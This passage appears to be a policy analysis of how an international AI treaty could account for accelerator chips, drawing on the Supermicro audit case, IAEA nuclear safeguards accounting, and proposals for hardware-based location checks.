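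The buyer should also have to report resales. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) describes a proposal under which exporters would notify BIS within a month of starting to move more than 100 controlled items to a foreign place or owner. If each item were an eight-accelerator server, an exporter could move 800 accelerators without notifying BIS. A buyer could also split a larger sale into batches of 99, so the limit should apply to a year's total.

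End-user statements would remain useful mainly as a record of who made a promise. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) calls them "self-representations" and points out that a company planning to divert goods will not admit it.

### What the auditor reports, and when

EY told Supermicro's audit committee about its doubts in late July 2024, and investors learned of them on 30 October. No rule required EY to tell anyone outside the company sooner. Under a treaty, the auditor should tell the treaty body and the client at the same time if it can no longer rely on managers' statements, if a buyer refuses access, or if the chip count is wrong by more than the allowed limit.

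Vendors would object that their staff would speak less freely to an auditor who reports to an international body. British auditors already have a stricter duty, since they must report suspected money laundering to the authorities and commit an offence if they tip off the client. Vendors might still withhold more than they do now, but a refusal would hamper auditors less if they could report it instead of only being able to resign.

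US rules gave Supermicro four business days to disclose EY's resignation, and it used all of them. A shorter deadline would not have helped much, because the damage came from the months before and after the announcement. Between EY's resignation and the overdue filings in February 2025, Supermicro sold about $2 billion of equipment a month without a completed audit for the current or previous year. BDO, which replaced EY, was also hired too late to observe a stock count at the end of June 2024.

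If a vendor loses its auditor or files more than 30 days late, a treaty could therefore require inspectors to count its stock within two weeks and copy its shipping records. The count would give the next auditor a reliable figure to start from, though it would not replace an audit.

### How nuclear inspectors account for material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. Its agreements with states follow its 1972 model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*. Each state keeps a national accounting system for its nuclear material, and the agency checks it independently.

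The facility operator records everything that enters, leaves or changes form. The state sends this information to the IAEA in the three reports set out in the agency's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* (2001). An inventory change report covers movements, a physical inventory listing covers what the operator found when it measured its stock, and a material balance report compares the two. Inspectors then check samples of the stock and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. The agency also compares one state's reported shipments with another's reported receipts.

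The agency calls any shortfall in the material balance "material unaccounted for". The calculation is the same as in the earlier check on a vendor's totals.

Suppose State B starts the year with 100,000 accelerators, receives 40,000, and exports or scraps 10,000. It should have 130,000. If inspectors find 128,500, then 1,500 are unaccounted for.

The 1972 model requires the agency's conclusion to state the unaccounted-for amount in each accounting area, with its limits of accuracy. A chip treaty should do the same. A finding that State B cannot account for 1,500 accelerators is more useful to other governments than an opinion that its declaration is fair in all material respects.

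The IAEA bases its inspection effort on what it needs to detect. Its glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Each material also has a detection time, about a month for unirradiated plutonium and a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors choose their samples to reach a set probability of detecting the loss of a significant quantity.

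The detection time for accelerators should be shorter than the time a prohibited project needs. If 2,048 chips can train a model in two months, the six months in Grunewald's estimate is too long. Reaching the same 95% in two months would take about three times as many inspections, which would still cost less than $10 a year per accelerator at his prices.

### Where chips differ from plutonium

Accelerators are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because each has a serial number. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% cannot be sure about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors can ask about each of State B's 1,500 missing accelerators. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American research centre, where about 0.45% were replaced each year. At that rate, ordinary wear could explain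 about 500 of State B's missing accelerators in a year, and it should be able to show the broken parts.

Finding undeclared material is harder. In 1992 the IAEA's chemical analysis of North Korean plutonium showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. Accelerators leave no such trace. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that accelerators are hard to tell from other computers at a distance.

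Even with chemical traces, the IAEA seldom gives a full assurance quickly. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the agency concluded in one annual round that all nuclear material in 72 countries remained in peaceful use. For 60 others, it had not finished its work on undeclared material, and for 45 more it lacked the extra powers that an additional protocol gives. For these 105 countries, it vouched only for what they had declared. The agency at first relied on inspecting declared facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, as Avellar and Grunewald note. It has since drawn on a wider range of information about each state.

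The United States and China, which have most of the world's accelerators, are among the countries that nuclear safeguards cover least. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA draws conclusions only about selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include both countries. A chip treaty would have to cover both, so its inspectors would need access that neither government has given the IAEA.

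AI chips also differ from nuclear material in how they are traded and used. Governments license nearly every movement of nuclear material, while distributors can resell servers to companies the vendor has never heard of. Plutonium has to reach the people who will use it, but a customer in one country can rent accelerators in another. The sentence at the start of this section would be true of State B even if all 100,000 of its accelerators were working for State A, so a treaty would need a separate check on who uses them.

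### What proposals for AI agreements ask of chip accounting

Proposals for verifying AI agreements give vendors' paperwork a small part. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that no undeclared computing exists. The second check would require inspectors to account for all known AI data centres and show that nobody has hidden centres or large scattered collections of chips. The six largely independent layers of evidence they propose do not include sales records. The layers are security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

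Their whistleblower layer fits the Supermicro case well, because the compliance staff who put holds on Company-1's shipments had concerns before any official did. Baker and colleagues rate such programmes as simple and ready to use, but say their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to using trade records. Governments could search customs data for accelerator imports that far exceed what a country's declared sites need. Banks could flag large purchases of AI hardware, and analysts could compare the payments with the customs data. In the New York case, Company-1's payments of about $2.5 billion passed through banks in New York, so a rule of this kind might have drawn attention to the company. The paper also lists ways to evade each method, such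 as paying through shell companies to avoid the bank checks and using domestically made or older chips to avoid the customs checks.

Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors at declared sites match the identifiers on the chips to the state's inventory. They cite the New START treaty as a precedent, which allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each to count missiles and warheads. An AI treaty would need far more visits, because 18 would cover only a small part of one large country's data centres.

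Scher and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, describe the most complete procedure for counting AI chips. Countries would report where their data centres are, count the AI chips in them and keep a registry of the chips' owners and locations. Inspectors would check each site for a random sample of the chips expected there, and cameras would monitor the site between visits. Governments could begin this at once if they were willing to let inspectors in. To make it easier, they suggest moving the chips into a few buildings, where owners could still use them remotely.

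Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than hunt for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. Existing chips are harder to track because there are millions of them and the two knew of no central record. Vendors' files are probably the best place to start one, though Scher and Thiergart suggest using intelligence, self-reporting and help from the few companies that make the chips.

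*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would start the count earlier, at fabrication, and follow each new chip through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored building. Any transfer outside the system would be presumed forbidden. The plan relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which does most of the advanced packaging that these chips need. A server vendor would be one of several stops on a monitored route, and its shipping records would matter less.

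The remaining gaps matter because the checks on chip use described in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) work only on chips that inspectors monitor, and running a finished model takes relatively few chips. High confidence would therefore require monitoring nearly all the relevant clusters. The paper leaves open how to achieve that.

### The case for audited vendor records

One argument for relying on vendors' sales records, if an auditor has checked them properly, is that they already exist and cover accelerators sold years ago, which no new tracking system can follow from the factory. They also link serial numbers to customers' names, and a handful of companies hold most of the records. After South Africa joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, IAEA inspectors used years of operating records from its uranium plants to judge whether it had declared all its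 enriched uranium, so old business records can support a judgement about a whole country.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) further supports this position. It recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with powers that let governments close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. Auditing vendors would be a cheap way to start.

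Vendors would resist sharing records that reveal their customers. Supermicro, for example, does not name the customer that brought in 28% of its revenue, which is information a competitor would want. Auditors could see customer names but pass on only serial numbers and country totals. Vendors could also scramble each serial number mathematically before sending it, so that the treaty body could match two lists without seeing the original numbers. The scrambling would need a secret key, since otherwise anyone could scramble every possible serial number until one matched.

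Audits of a seller's records are weakest at the first buyer. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on export documents as low in effectiveness because a moderately resourced smuggler can defeat them when they are used alone. If the indictment is right, a perfect audit of Supermicro's shipments would have shown Company-1 as the holder of every server that went to China. The position holds only if "properly audited" includes the buyer's books and premises, in which case most of the assurance comes from the site visits.

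### The case for using records only as a cross-check

A more cautious view is that inspectors should use sales records only to look for contradictions, never as proof. Because a smuggler has to make every record agree, an inspector needs to find only one mismatch. Hindenburg Research needed no access to Supermicro to find that its products were reaching Russia, because customs data conflicted with the company's statements. Company-1's orders would have needed 50 to 100 megawatts of power, and an electricity supplier could have confirmed whether it was providing that much. This method costs little and requires no accountant's opinion. It also reduces the secrecy problem, since inspectors would ask for details only where something looked wrong.

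Looking for contradictions in sales records works badly if the records contain many innocent errors. Suppose a country has 300,000 accelerators and 1% of the entries in vendors' files are out of date or in the wrong quarter. Inspectors trying to detect 2,000 hidden accelerators would find 3,000 discrepancies from these errors alone, and a state that had hidden the accelerators could blame the vendors. Contradictions are weak evidence of cheating unless the records are accurate, so this approach needs much of the auditing it was meant to avoid.

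A match between two records proves little when the same person supplied both. Company-1's end-user documents matched its leases, allegedly because the same people had arranged them. Inspectors should rely only on comparisons between records from parties that do not deal with each other, such as a vendor and an electricity company.

### The case for checking the hardware

The remaining view is that verification should rely on the accelerators themselves instead of paper records. A dummy server cannot produce a signature from a chip's secret key, and the time a chip takes to reply can rule out a distant location regardless of what is on the invoice. The reply reveals only roughly where the chip is, so the owner discloses less than it would by opening its ledger. The system would also be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the software and between $2.5 million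 and $12.5 million a year for the network of trusted computers. They rate the method as highly effective, but acknowledge that the rating rests on their own judgement.

Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary working version of location checks on the H100, and a House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Devices that would measure how much computing a chip does are further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that puts on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness", with no functional prototypes.

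Hardware checks can begin before the technology is ready. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those accelerators to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace faulty accelerators, so losing one for a few days would disrupt them little. An owner whose accelerators were in China would struggle to get them to Bangkok by the deadline, especially if it had to use a known courier that recorded where it collected them. A treaty body could run the same checks using its own offices.

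All of these checks require a list of accelerators, because a random request can go only to one whose serial number someone has recorded. The checks would miss any accelerator that nobody has registered. Nvidia can supply serial numbers for the chips it made, but the vendor's records show who should have each one and therefore whom to ask. Location checks also cannot show where servers in storage are, and Company-1's servers were allegedly in storage. Hardware checks can therefore replace the end-user statement and much of the paperwork on location, but the vendor's build and shipping records are still needed to know which accelerators to check.

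### When the state is hiding the chips

Nearly everything above assumes that the cheater is a company, but Scher and Thiergart assume it is a government prepared to spend billions of dollars. They doubt that existing chips could protect their secret keys from such a government. A state that extracted a key could use a computer in a declared data centre to impersonate an accelerator located elsewhere.

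A government can also direct the people who keep and check the records. For more than a decade, China did not let the PCAOB fully inspect accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, although those firms audited companies listed in New York. It agreed to full inspections in 2022, after the US passed a law that could remove the companies from American exchanges. A Chinese firm that signed off on a vendor's count of accelerators would be under the same government's control.

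If State A imports its accelerators, the foreign vendors' audited shipments and the chip designer's lists set a minimum for what it should declare, though they would miss any that reach it through pass-through companies. If State A makes its own, an independent count has to start at the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that nobody can build a secret plant for the most advanced chips today because the plants are too large and complex. If so, inspectors would only need to watch known plants. China already makes accelerators, and audits of Supermicro and other foreign vendors would not cover them. A treaty that includes China would therefore need inspectors or cameras inside its plants.
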